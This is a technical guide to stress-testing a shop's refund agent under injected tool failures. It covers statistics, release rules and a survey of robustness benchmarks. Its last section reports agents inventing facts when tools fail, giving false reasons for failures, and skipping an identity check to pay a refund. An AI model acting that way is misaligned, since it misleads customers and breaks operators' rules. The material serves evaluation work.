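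For this stress test, a mixture of the two designs works best. The tester draws the other conditions at random and runs each draw at all three failure rates, because the failure rate is the main comparison. If the tester suspects a particular interaction, such as impatient customers making lost refund confirmations worse, they can check it with a small factorial test of those two conditions.

### How the mix changes the answer

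The overall success rate is a weighted sum over tasks as well as personas. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example in which the agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. The overall rate is 35% if the first task makes up three-quarters of the work, but would be 50% if the two were equally common.

The mix of personas also changes the measured effect of doubling the failure rate. In the invented example above, the drop is 9 points if half the customers are impatient but 5.4 points if a fifth are. Weighting the personas by real traffic therefore matters as much for the drop as for the success rate. The same is true of weighting the tasks. Koc and colleagues derived their tasks from more than 10 million real requests, but their averages count every task equally, however common the request.

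### What a shared seed can match

Paired runs at 1× and 2× the tool failure rate start under the same conditions. They diverge when the model happens to make a different choice or when an extra failure occurs at 2×. After that, the shared seed matches much less of what happens in the two runs.

Suppose the delivery lookup fails only in the 2× run. The agent then calls the carrier's tracking service, so any failure there has no counterpart in the 1× run, which never calls that service. The tracking service gives a later delivery date, the agent asks the customer about it, and the simulated customer writes a reply that does not occur in the 1× run. The injector still gives the first refund call the same random number in both runs, but by then the agent may be refunding a different amount.

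The difference in outcome still fairly measures the harm from the higher failure rate, because it includes these knock-on effects. But the tester cannot compare the two logs call by call as if the later failures were matched.

At failure rates of 2% and 4%, each call has a 2% chance of failing only in the 2× run, so about 18% of pairs with ten calls will have an extra failure. In the other 82%, any difference comes from the model's own randomness. If success falls by 6 points overall, it must fall by about 33 points among the 18% with an extra failure.

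Comparing runs that hit a failure with runs that did not gives a misleading measure of this effect. An agent that is already struggling makes more calls and therefore hits more failures, so part of the gap would reflect the difficulty of the task.

Running the 1× condition twice with the same seeds is a useful check on the stress test. If the test finds a clear difference between these identical conditions, the test is faulty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check, which compares two samples from the same model.

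### Calculating the margin of error

Suppose the shop has 40 tasks, including refunds, exchanges and address changes. The tester draws ten sets of conditions for each task and runs each set at all three failure rates, which takes 1,200 runs. The agent succeeds in 93% of runs with no injected failures, 90% at 1× and 84% at 2×. (These figures, and the rest of the example, are invented.)

The simplest calculation treats the 400 runs at each rate as independent. The 95% margin of error for the drop from 1× to 2× is then:

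1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/400 + 0.84 × 0.16/400) = 4.6 percentage points

The result is a drop of 6 points, plus or minus 4.6, which seems to show that doubling the failure rate does harm.

But ten runs of the same task tend to end alike, so they are not independent. If the agent misunderstands the policy on exchanging discontinued kettles, it will probably fail that task with every customer. In the extreme case, 36 of the 40 tasks always succeed and the other four always fail. Nine of the ten runs of each task then add no information, so the 90% success rate is based on 40 observations instead of 400. Its margin of error is 9.3 percentage points, compared with 2.9 if the runs were independent.

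Treating answers to related questions as independent can make the standard error too small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on real tests. For a set of maths questions that repeats each question in many languages, the correct standard error was 1.88 times the one calculated by assuming independence. For a reading test with several questions about each passage, it was 3.05 times as large. Paraphrases of one request are much like translations of one question, so twenty rewordings of the refund request should not be counted as twenty independent tasks.

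The usual remedy is to resample tasks instead of runs. A program draws 40 tasks at random from the 40, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs of each task it draws, and recalculates the drop. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) used this method on 15 tasks with five repetitions each. Intervals calculated from individual attempts would typically have been about 1.5 times narrower and would have understated the uncertainty.

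For the shop, the answer depends on how the lost successes are spread over the tasks. Suppose 28 tasks succeed in all ten runs at both tool failure rates, eight fall from nine successes to six when the rate doubles, and four succeed twice at either rate. The totals are 360 and 336 successes, or 90% and 84%. The same totals could also arise if three tasks fell from ten successes to two and the other 37 did not change.

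| How the tester calculates the margin (worked figures) | Drop from 1× to 2× |
|---|---|
| 400 independent runs at each rate | 6 ± 4.6 points |
| 40 tasks, ignoring that both rates use the same tasks | 6 ± 11.2 points |
| 40 paired tasks, loss spread over eight tasks | 6 ± 3.8 points |
| 40 paired tasks, loss concentrated in three tasks | 6 ± 6.6 points |

The second row uses the same results as the third. The only difference is that the third row first calculates each task's own drop, then measures how much those drops vary. A task that is hard at 1× is usually hard at 2× as well, and subtracting one rate from the other removes that shared difficulty. If s₁ and s₂ are a task's success rates at the two failure rates and n is the number of tasks, the variance of the average drop is:

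(Var(s₁) + Var(s₂) − 2 Cov(s₁, s₂)) / n

The covariance is high when the same tasks are hard at both rates. If s₁ and s₂ vary equally from task to task and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. In the shop's example, the same agent runs the same tasks at both rates, so the correlation is 0.89 and pairing removes almost nine-tenths of the variance. Most of this gain comes from using the same tasks. Also sharing the persona, wording and seed reduces the remaining noise within each task.

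In the last row, the interval includes zero because the drop comes from only three tasks. About 4% of the resampled sets would contain none of the three and so show no drop. The tester has reason to doubt that a new set of tasks would show the same loss, but should still find out what went wrong in those three.

Real margins of error can be even wider. Xie and colleagues searched for damaging personas and resampled the tasks to estimate the uncertainty in their results. The 25.3-point fall in telecoms support had an interval of 12.3 to 38.9 points. The 6.8-point fall in shop support, close to the drop in this example, had an interval from a 19.8-point fall to a 5.6-point rise.

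### More tasks or more runs

Adding runs reduces only part of the uncertainty. Let B be the variance in true success rates between tasks, and W the average variance of a single run within a task. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is:

(B + W/N) / M

As N grows, W/N shrinks towards zero but B stays the same. In an example where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, Miller calculates that two runs per task reduce the variance by a third compared with one run, and four runs reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. By the same formula, going from ten runs per task to twenty reduces the variance by only about 8%, while doubling the number of tasks halves it with the same total number of runs.

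These margins assume that the tester wants to know about tasks beyond the 40 in the test. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, more runs can make the estimate for a fixed set of tasks as precise as the tester likes. If the shop's agent will only handle these 40 tasks, the margin in the third row falls to just over 3 points. But new products and policies keep creating new kinds of request, so the wider margin is usually right.

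The number of tasks also limits how small a drop the test can detect. If the loss is spread as in the third row, reducing the margin from 3.8 to 2 points would take about 142 tasks. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, calculates how many items a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference. It is better to do this calculation before writing the tasks than after getting an inconclusive result.

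### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two other measures describe how success is spread over repeated runs. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and comes from tests of code generation. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k runs succeed, and comes from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the standard estimates are:

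pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With eight successes in ten runs, pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, and on average that shortcut makes the agent look slightly too consistent. The tester calculates the measure for each task, then averages over tasks.

Two agents with the same single-run success rate can have very different pass^k. If the first agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, its pass^3 is 51% and its pass@3 is 99%. If the second always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, both are 80%. The second agent is easier to manage, because the shop can find the tasks it always fails and send them to a person.

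In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 62.5% of single runs. It succeeded at least once in 75.1% of sets of three attempts, and all three times in 48.8%. If every task had the same 62.5% chance of success and every attempt were independent, the last two figures would be 94.7% and 24.4%. The tasks therefore differed greatly in difficulty. All three attempts failed in about a quarter of the sets, and results were mixed in roughly another quarter.

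Some of those mixed results may come from the grading. A language model graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Inconsistent grading lowers pass^3 even if the agent does the same thing every time. The shop can avoid most of this by checking its simulated accounts with ordinary code.

The best agent on single runs is not always the most consistent. In the Claude Code harness, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 63.0% of single runs, but it succeeded three times out of three in only 44.7% of cases. In the Pi harness, the figures were 61.0% and 48.3%. The differences can be much larger with more repetitions. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of the tasks but every time on only 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single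 runs, with 58.3%, but second on succeeding all 20 times, with 46.9%.

Reporting the best of several attempts can therefore make an agent look much better than its average performance. Zhang and colleagues compared the best of four attempts with the average of four in 76 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the best was higher in every one. For MiniMax M3 on the programming tasks, the gap was 19.4 percentage points. A programmer may realistically get the higher figure by running four candidate solutions through a reliable test, but this doesn't work for a refund agent, because each attempt may move money and nobody checks four versions before the customer sees one.

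Consistency doesn't guarantee quality. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash scored the same on pass@3 and pass^3 for one group of 18 analytical tasks because it failed all three attempts at every task.

The stress test changes the persona, wording and failures from run to run, so pass^k here is the chance that k different customers with the same problem all get the right result. Comparing it at 1× and 2× failure rates shows whether success dropped on the weaker tasks or the reliable ones. When a 6-point drop in single-run success is spread over the eight weaker tasks, pass^10 stays at 70% because the same 28 tasks succeed ten times out of ten at both rates. When the same drop comes from three reliable tasks collapsing, pass^10 falls by 7.5 points.

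*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tests such changes by counting the tasks that go from always succeeding to not always succeeding, and those that go the other way, then using McNemar's test to check whether the imbalance could be due to chance. When three tasks change, all three would move in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time, so three tasks getting worse and none getting better is weak evidence on its own. The test also misses the first pattern, because the eight weaker tasks were not fully reliable at 1×.

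### Recording cost, harm and how runs end

A few runs can use far more tokens than the rest, and an average doesn't show this. Zhang and colleagues recorded each run's token use in 90 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The mean was higher than the median in 89 of them, and about seven to twelve times as high in the three most extreme cases. In one combination, the 5% of runs that used the most tokens accounted for about 83% of the total, and almost all the tokens were used on failed attempts.

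A stress test is likely to widen the spread of cost and time between runs, because retries lengthen the runs that go wrong. The tester should record the median, 95th percentile and maximum for both cost and time, along with the total cost divided by the number of successes. The tester should also check whether the low-cost runs succeeded, since a run costs little if the agent gives up after two calls.

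The tester also needs to record harm separately from success. In ShellBench, 9.9% of the 26,151 runs that met every requirement for correct work still broke a safety requirement. On a task about freight charges, 40.3% of all submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that their safety grades are pass or fail and do not measure how much harm an error would do. By their reading, six of the ten safety requirements agents failed most often in the public part of the test also count silence as a failure, so some of these failures are incomplete answers.

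The shop can compare outcomes simply by measuring them in money. Handing a case to staff takes a few minutes of their work, wrongly refusing a £30 refund costs the customer £30 and perhaps loses the shop their business, and paying a refund twice costs the shop £30. The tester can add up these losses, but should also read the worst ten runs in full, because an average would hide one £3,000 mistake.

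How the run ended is just as important. The agent may have recovered from a tool failure, stopped safely and told the customer the truth, or claimed a success that did not happen. Whether the software finished normally doesn't show which of these happened. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of multi-day office work, Kimi K2.7 finished normally in every run with one harness but scored only 12 out of 100. With another harness, it finished normally in 53% of runs and scored 59.

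The shop's 400 runs at each rate might end as follows.

| How the run ended (invented figures) | 1× | 2× |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without meeting a tool failure | 304 | 247 |
| Completed after a tool failure | 56 | 89 |
| Handed to staff with an accurate explanation | 30 | 44 |
| Claimed a success that did not happen | 8 | 12 |
| Made the same payment twice | 2 | 8 |

The success rate falls by 6 points, or 24 runs. More than half of those runs became handovers, which the shop can probably tolerate. Duplicate payments rise from two to eight. This increase accounts for only 1.5 points of the drop, but it is the result most likely to change the decision.

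Some runs fail because the test itself broke. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeats each task five times and excludes runs with signs of an infrastructure failure, such as exhausted credit, a dead test environment or no tool calls. This makes sense when measuring the agent alone, but in a stress test it could remove some of the agent's worst runs, because an agent that retries endlessly may exhaust its own credit. The tester should exclude a run only when the cause lies outside both the agent and its harness, repeat it with the same seed, and report the number of exclusions at each failure rate. If there are many more exclusions at the doubled rate, the agent is probably causing some of them.

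### Writing the release rule in advance

Writing the rule for releasing the agent before seeing the results prevents a team from looking for reasons to release it afterwards. Otherwise, the team could excuse a disappointing success rate because costs were low, or dismiss duplicate payments because they all came from one odd task. The rule needs a limit for each quantity that matters and a method for taking the margin of error into account.

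The rule for passing at 2× should require the whole interval to stay on the acceptable side of a limit. If the rule required only "no significant drop", a smaller test would be easier to pass. With ten tasks instead of 40, the third row's margin would roughly double to 7.5 points, so the interval would run from a 13.5-point drop to a 1.5-point gain and the drop would no longer be significant. Under the interval rule, if the shop can tolerate a drop of at most 10 points, the ten-task test fails because it cannot rule out a 13.5-point drop. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses the same principle and fixes in advance how small a difference must be to count as no real change.

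The shop might write a rule like this one. The results come from the worked example, with the loss spread over eight tasks.

| Requirement (invented limits) | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for success at 1× stays above 80% | 82.6% to 97.4% | Yes |
| Interval for the drop from 1× to 2× stays below 10 points | 2.2 to 9.8 points | Yes |
| False claims of success in at most 1% of runs at 1× | 2% | No |
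| No duplicate payment at 1× | 2 payments | No |
| 95th percentile of cost at 1× is at most 40p | 31p | Yes |

The shop would not release this agent, although it meets both requirements on success. If the loss had been concentrated in three tasks, the agent would also have failed the second requirement, because with a margin of 6.6 points the drop could be as large as 12.6 points. The last three requirements use counts and percentiles without margins, so they are easy to apply, but an agent can pass them by luck. Seeing no duplicate payments in 400 runs, for example, would not prove that the agent never makes them.

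The shop should base the limits on its own costs. At a thousand refunds a day, a 10-point drop means a hundred more cases for staff, so the shop can ask whether it has enough people to handle them. It should also decide in advance what to do with an unclear result. A tester who keeps adding a few tasks and stops as soon as the interval meets the limit gives a bad agent several chances to pass. One solution is to plan a single second round with a fixed number of new tasks and a stricter limit.

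### Searching for the worst condition

After the main comparison, the tester can divide the results by persona, tool, wording and type of task to see where the agent did worst, but some groups will look bad by chance. If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% false alarm rate, and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The lowest success rate among many personas is misleading for the same reason.

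If the tester decides on the comparisons in advance, Holm's correction can control false alarms. It ranks the comparisons by p-value, smallest first. With 20 comparisons, the first p-value must be no higher than 0.05/20, the second no higher than 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The correction works only if it covers every comparison the tester made, and *evalci* applies it to all of them, including any the tester might not report.

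A more open search needs new tasks to confirm its findings. In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) divide the tasks into two halves. On the first half, they choose the best workflow for the agent and search for a type of task on which that workflow's advantage weakens. They define task types only by features known before a run, such as the length of the request or the tools it needs. They then repeat the comparison on the second half, keeping the same workflow and task type. If resampling the first half keeps producing different task types, they make no claim about any of them.

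They applied this method to two small open models, running each on 80 τ-bench tasks with two seeds and three workflows, for 480 runs per model. One workflow was a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, another added planning and a verification step, and the third asked for approval before irreversible actions. With the first model, Qwen3-8B, the verification workflow beat the simple loop by 3.75 points on the first 40 tasks but tied with it on the other 40. With the second model, the search chose the approval workflow, whose advantage on the other 40 tasks was 2.5 points, too small to confirm.

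Xu and colleagues planned ten claims for each model and confirmed none of them. This is only weak evidence that the workflows perform equally well. In simulations with 40 tasks, where the search gave most of the weight to about 20 of them, the method detected a real 10-point effect only 4% of the time. In a separate simulation with 200 tasks and a larger, deliberately added weakness, it found and confirmed the weakness in 65% of trials. The standard intervals were also slightly too narrow with 40 tasks, covering all ten claims in 90.6% to 93.5% of simulations instead of the intended 95%.

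The shop's 40 tasks are too few to divide in half, so it can search all of them for weaknesses, then write new tasks to test the one or two that matter most. If the agent seems to pay impatient customers twice when the payment service is slow, the tester might write 40 new refund tasks with those conditions and count the duplicate payments. A single duplicate payment in the original runs justifies finding and fixing the bug, but the tester needs results from the new tasks before quoting a rate.

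## What tests have found about current agents

In six recent studies, researchers deliberately made agents' tools fail, and in four of them they also disturbed the user's side of the conversation. Most models coped well with a failure probability of 20% in one study, while scores fell by 60% in another. Much of this difference comes from how long the failures lasted and what the researchers counted as success.

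### Repetition, rewording and failures in one grid

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) came closest to the full stress test by varying three conditions together. It defines a "reliability surface", R(k, ε, λ), as the value of pass^k when the tester rewords the request with intensity ε and makes tools fail with intensity λ.

Gupta tested a small grid of 20 tasks (five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping), three levels of rewording and two levels of tool failure, with two runs per setting. Two kinds of agent ran every combination, for a total of 480 runs per model: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion, which also reviews its own failures. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, date from 2024 and are now old.

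Averaged over both failure settings, Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with the heaviest rewording. GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. The heaviest rewording also added irrelevant details and had users correct themselves partway through, so some of the drop may come from changes in user behaviour rather than wording.

At the higher failure setting, 17.5% of tool calls fail. Half of these failures are timeouts and temporary rate limits, and the rest are truncated results, changed data formats and out-of-date data. Gupta reports that tool failures lowered ReAct's performance by 7.5 percentage points and Reflexion's by 10. ReAct recovered from 38 of the 47 errors it encountered and Reflexion from 35 of 52, which Gupta takes as a sign that self-review makes failures worse. But the 14-point gap between those recovery rates has a margin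 of error of about 17 points, even if every error was independent.

The same caution applies to the finding that rate limits do the most harm. In a separate experiment with 80 runs for each kind of failure, agents completed 75 runs with only rate limits, two fewer than with the usual mixture. They completed 78 with truncated results and 79 with timeouts.

That experiment's results are also hard to reconcile with the main one's. Its success rate of 96.3% (77 out of 80) is almost the same as the 96.9% that Gupta gives for agents under no stress. If those runs used the original wording, tool failures may have lowered success mainly in runs with reworded requests. Such a grid can detect this kind of interaction, but two runs of 20 tasks are too few to establish it. Gupta also claims that single-run success overestimates reliability by 20% to 40%, but the lowest success rate reported on the surface,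 under both kinds of stress, is 84.0%, only 13 points below the unstressed figure.

Gupta defined three failure rates, 7.5%, 17.5% and 27.5%, but tested only 17.5% and zero. Testing 7.5% as well would have shown the effect of slightly more than doubling the rate, but the comparison would have been hard to interpret because the 17.5% setting also adds rate limits and out-of-date data. A tester who doubles the failure rate needs to keep the mix of failures the same.

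### A failure probability of 20%

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, are long out of date. Even the newest, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are older than the GPT-6 models in ShellBench.

The Princeton researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then ran the tasks with five rewordings, with altered data formats and parameter names, and with a 20% chance of faults in the tools, their interfaces and their login checks.

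They measure robustness to each kind of stress as a ratio:

R = min(A_stress / A₀, 1)

where A₀ is the success rate under normal conditions and A_stress is the rate under stress. The shop's agent, which succeeded in 93% of runs without failures and 84% at the stress rate, would score 0.90. So would an agent that fell from 40% to 36%, although it lost less than half as many successes. The cap at 1 also lowers the average slightly. If failures have no effect on an agent, bad luck in the stressed runs will reduce its score, but good luck cannot raise the score above 1.

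A separate score, outcome consistency, measures whether identical runs of a task have the same outcome. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is a task's success rate over its five runs. A task that always fails therefore scores 1, the same as a task that always succeeds. Using only five runs also makes the score slightly too high on average. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0 but will average 0.2.

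The overall reliability score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the agent's confidence. It rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so.

Tool failures and changed formats made little difference to most models. Rewording instructions made more difference, and some models handled it much worse than others. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary on the study's live dashboard, reports the same pattern and calls it counterintuitive. A likely reason is that agents can recognise a tool failure from an explicit error message but get no such message when they misunderstand a request.

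If every failure is temporary, retries can overcome most of them even at a 20% failure rate. With two retries allowed per call, only 7.7% of ten-call runs would include a call that fails all three times. Scores close to the maximum therefore show that these models coped with these faults, but provide little evidence about how they would handle longer outages. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only some of the changes agents face in practice, and they used a single harness for each benchmark.

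### When every tool stays broken

Iannillo and colleagues found much larger losses. They based their mix of failures on 57,240 discussion threads from the public repositories of 1,774 MCP tool servers. GPT-4o sorted the threads by the type of failure and how long it lasted, and two researchers checked the method by labelling 117 threads themselves. About three-quarters of the threads described no failure.

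Of the 13,824 usable failure reports, 91% described failures that lasted until someone fixed them. Explicit errors made up 71%, wrong or malformed results 19%, and late or missing responses 10%. These are shares of reported failures, not operational rates, and the researchers acknowledge that the figures overstate permanent failures, since people rarely report outages that last only seconds.

The tests covered gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two open models that OpenAI released in 2025, in three harnesses. Each combination of model and harness attempted 25 tasks three times under three conditions: with the injector absent, present but inactive, and active. A language model marked the answers out of 10. With the injector active, the average mark for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23.

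Most of this fall came from how the injector worked. It chose a failure at the first tool call of a run, and if the failure was permanent, it affected every later call to every tool. In most runs, the agent therefore had no properly working tool at any point. When the failure was an explicit error, neither retrying nor switching tools could help, so the agent could only answer from memory or say it couldn't complete the task. For the refund agent, this would be like losing the order database, the payment service and the email system for a whole conversation.

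The results fit this explanation. Runs with at least one failure averaged 2.72, but additional failures did not lower the score further. Scores fell least on tasks that a model can do without tools. They fell 19% on unit conversion and 97% on a task that needed live data about video games.

The study's title says that scale "does not purchase fault tolerance", but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The researchers compared what share of its normal score each model kept when tools failed. The estimated difference was almost zero, but its 95% interval ran from −0.39 to 0.37, so either model could have a real advantage. The larger model completed 91.1% of runs under failures and the smaller one 95.6%, but half of that gap already existed without failures. Eighteen of the larger model's 20 unfinished runs hit the time limit. Both models ran on the same desktop computer, where the larger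 one was probably slower.

The harness may matter more. Agents built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, lost 4.3 points when tools failed, and those in the other two harnesses lost 0.8 to 0.9 points more. Only one of these differences was statistically significant, and only barely. Agents' behaviour clearly differed between harnesses, though. After a failed call, agents in the MCP-Bench harness tried a different tool 68% of the time, compared with 33% in the other two. The MCP-Bench harness prompts the model for a new plan every round, whereas the others end the run as soon as the model writes a message without a tool call, even if the message only comments on an error.

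### One failed call

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou and colleagues made only the first tool call fail but still found large losses in performance. The benchmark has 199 single-request tasks and 22 ways to disturb them, each linked to a bug report or a published study. Four change the wording of the request or the tool descriptions, six add confusing duplicate tools, six give misleading hints about cost or speed, and six replace the result of the first call with an error. The errors are a timeout, a rate limit, a refused login, a server fault, a garbled response and a message that a parameter is no longer valid.

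One study tested 21 models once on each item: 20 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini. Changes in wording lowered success rates by less than 5 percentage points, duplicate tools typically by 10 to 20, misleading hints by about 40, and tool errors by about 30. For example, o4-mini succeeded on 70.9% of unmodified tasks but only 43.3% when the first call failed.

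Larger models did not reliably lose fewer points. Errors lowered Qwen3's score by 29 points with 8 billion parameters, 25 with 14 billion and 38 with 32 billion. In another model family, MUA-RL, all three losses were between 20 and 23 points. Each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the Qwen3 results suggest that the largest model lost more than the middle one but do not establish a general trend.

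The scoring counts some sensible responses as failures. An agent gets credit only if its first action after the error is a correct call to the intended tool. An agent that reports a refused login to the user gets no credit. A refund agent would also fail if it checked whether its first payment had gone through before trying again, although the shop would want it to check.

The researchers also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on tasks with the 16 kinds of disturbance that do not involve errors. Although the model never practised recovering from errors, the loss they caused fell from 31.5 to 23.1 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the training made the model more persistent. An earlier version, trained only on clean tasks, failed 808 error tasks, making a wrong call in 428 and giving up without a call in 380. The new version failed 702, with about 462 wrong calls and 240 cases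 of giving up.

The new version gave up about 140 fewer times but made about 34 more wrong calls. This is a good trade when the tool only looks things up. For a tool that pays refunds, retrying is useful only if the agent first checks what its last attempt did.

### Longer tasks and deliberately harmful noise

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCE-Bench*, tested how tool failures affect an agent on long planning tasks, such as filling the gaps in a course timetable without breaking limits on cost or workload. They randomly rejected 0%, 10% or 30% of the tool calls made by one open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Its performance fell noticeably at 10% and further at 30%, especially on timetables with many gaps and many misleading options. The paper presents these results as colour-coded grids, without averages.

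The length of the tasks probably explains why even a 10% rejection rate did visible damage. Without failures, the model took an average of 156 steps per task across the whole benchmark, so a 10% rate means about 16 failed calls in a run, and 30% means about 47. The agent can also make only a limited number of certain queries, so failures would do extra harm if rejected calls counted towards those limits. The experiment used one timetable for each of the 54 combinations of length and difficulty, so the results for any single combination are not reliable.

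Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, searched for conditions that hurt agents' performance. They identified common problems in real logs, such as vague requests and incomplete tool results, and had a language model add similar problems to benchmark tasks. They then adjusted that model's instructions to lower a strong agent's score as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. They used the same final instructions to generate the problems for every agent in the main comparison.

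Researchers tested 24 models, from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, from late 2025. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, GPT-5.2 succeeded 81% of the time normally, 72% with noise in the user's messages and 61% with noise in the tool results. Noisy tools lowered every model's success rate more than noisy users did on this benchmark. On VitaBench, another set of interactive tasks, the two kinds of noise lowered success rates about equally. GPT-5.2 fell from 53% to 45% with either one.

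Noise also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3-Max had the highest normal score on τ²-bench, 87%, but fell to 56% with noisy tools, below GPT-5.2, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A shop that chose its model by ordinary benchmark scores could pick one that performs worse with bad data. But Wang and colleagues tuned the noise to do damage, so their figures, like those from a persona found by search, cannot predict average success in real use.

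### Why the results differ

| Study | Tool failures | What the researchers scored | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | 17.5% of calls | Final state of a simulated database | 7.5 to 10 points lower |
| Rabanser and colleagues | 20% probability | Success compared with normal | Little change in most models |
| Iannillo and colleagues | Every call in most runs | Quality of the final answer | 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 |
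| Zhou and colleagues | First call only | The next tool call | About 30 points lower |
| Yang and colleagues | 10% and 30% of calls | Completed plan | Visible decline |
| Wang and colleagues | Tuned to do damage | Task success | 81% to 61% for GPT-5.2 on τ²-bench |

The failure rate alone cannot explain these differences. A single failure reduced agents' performance far more in AgentRobustBench than a 20% failure probability did in the Princeton study. Some of this gap comes from the choice of models. Zhou and colleagues mostly tested small open models, and Woo, Conde and Reviriego, in their work on error messages, also found that such models rarely repeat a call after a temporary error. Scoring explains some of the rest, because an agent in the Princeton study could make a bad second call and still finish the task.

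The fall that Iannillo and colleagues measured happened because the faults persisted. They were in effect testing what an agent does when nothing works, while Rabanser and colleagues were testing whether it can get past an occasional fault. The shop needs to know both. Its 1× and 2× runs cover occasional faults, and a separate set of runs with the payment service down throughout would cover a long outage.

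Findings on model size also differ. The Princeton researchers report that robustness generally improves with size, while the other two studies that examined size found no consistent benefit. This may be partly because the Princeton measure includes rewording and changed formats as well as failures, and partly because a larger model can do little more than a smaller one when no tool works. None of these studies shows that a small model would handle a payment timeout as well as a current frontier model.

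Agents lost under 5 points when requests were reworded in AgentRobustBench and nearly 9 in ReliabilityBench. An agent in AgentRobustBench had to turn one complete request into the right tool call, while those in ReliabilityBench had to carry out longer tasks. Some of ReliabilityBench's rewordings also added distractions and corrections. AgentNoiseBench went further and included users who contradicted themselves or changed the subject. Such changes are closer to personas than to paraphrases, so their results should not count as evidence that agents are sensitive to wording alone.

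Differences in the software around the model could explain more of the disagreement, but the evidence is weak. The gap between Gupta's two kinds of agent could be due to chance. Iannillo and colleagues ran the same models and tasks in three harnesses, but agents in one harness made more tool calls and so met more failures. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the harness's error handling from the effect of the number of errors.

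### Inventing results, giving false reasons and breaking rules

A language model can write a plausible answer even when a tool returns nothing. If the delivery lookup fails, the refund agent might still tell the customer that the parcel arrived on Tuesday. The customer cannot tell that the date did not come from the delivery record.

Iannillo and colleagues found plausible answers that were not based on evidence from tools in 27 of the 450 runs with failures, 21 of the 450 runs with an inactive failure injector and 16 of the 450 runs with no injector. Failures therefore added few such answers overall. The clearest increase, from 3 to 9, was in agents built with OpenAI's toolkit, and even that could be due to chance. A tester who looked only at the runs with failures would overestimate the effect of failures, because agents also gave such answers without them.

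Some scoring methods reward this habit. In one run, gpt-oss-120B did a set of unit conversions from memory without calling a tool, and the judge gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. In another, the model told the user that its map search was unavailable and offered to try something else, and it scored 0 on every measure. A shop that chose between agents by this score would favour the one that hides failures. The researchers also calculated a stricter score that gives no credit for fulfilling the task when the judge rates tool use very low. Performance fell by 63% on that score, instead of 58%.

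Answers that mix real data with memory are harder to detect. In a task about the nutritional content of fruit, the agent retrieved some figures and filled in the rest from memory, with varying accuracy. Another agent lost access to its tool for finding academic events and listed upcoming AI conferences from memory. The judge gave the answer 9.4 and the researchers considered it accurate, but a list of future events soon goes out of date.

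The tester can find such answers in the refund test by comparing each factual claim in the agent's messages with the tool results in the log. If the agent gives a delivery date and no successful call returned one, either the customer supplied the date or the agent invented it. A program can check dates and amounts, and a person can read the rest.

An agent can also give the wrong reason for a failure. When tools refused access throughout a run, gpt-oss-120B repeatedly guessed that it had used the wrong parameters or format. In the planning notes that the researchers examined, the model never worked out whether an error was temporary or permanent. One run that needed a fortune-telling tool ended with the model apologising that it lacked the ability to run such tools, when in fact it had them but they were broken.

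A false reason can be worse for the customer than an error message. Suppose the payment service is down and the agent says that shop policy does not allow refunds for kettles. The customer may give up a valid claim, when they would probably have come back later if told about the outage. Either way the task fails and no money is paid, so the tester has to record the stated reason separately and check it against the log and the policy.

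The third risk is that the agent breaks a rule to finish the task. If the identity check times out, the refund agent can hand the case to staff or pay without checking. Paying produces the expected £30 refund, so a test that checks only the payment will count it as a success. The tester therefore needs to include the identity check in the success criteria and make that tool fail in some runs.

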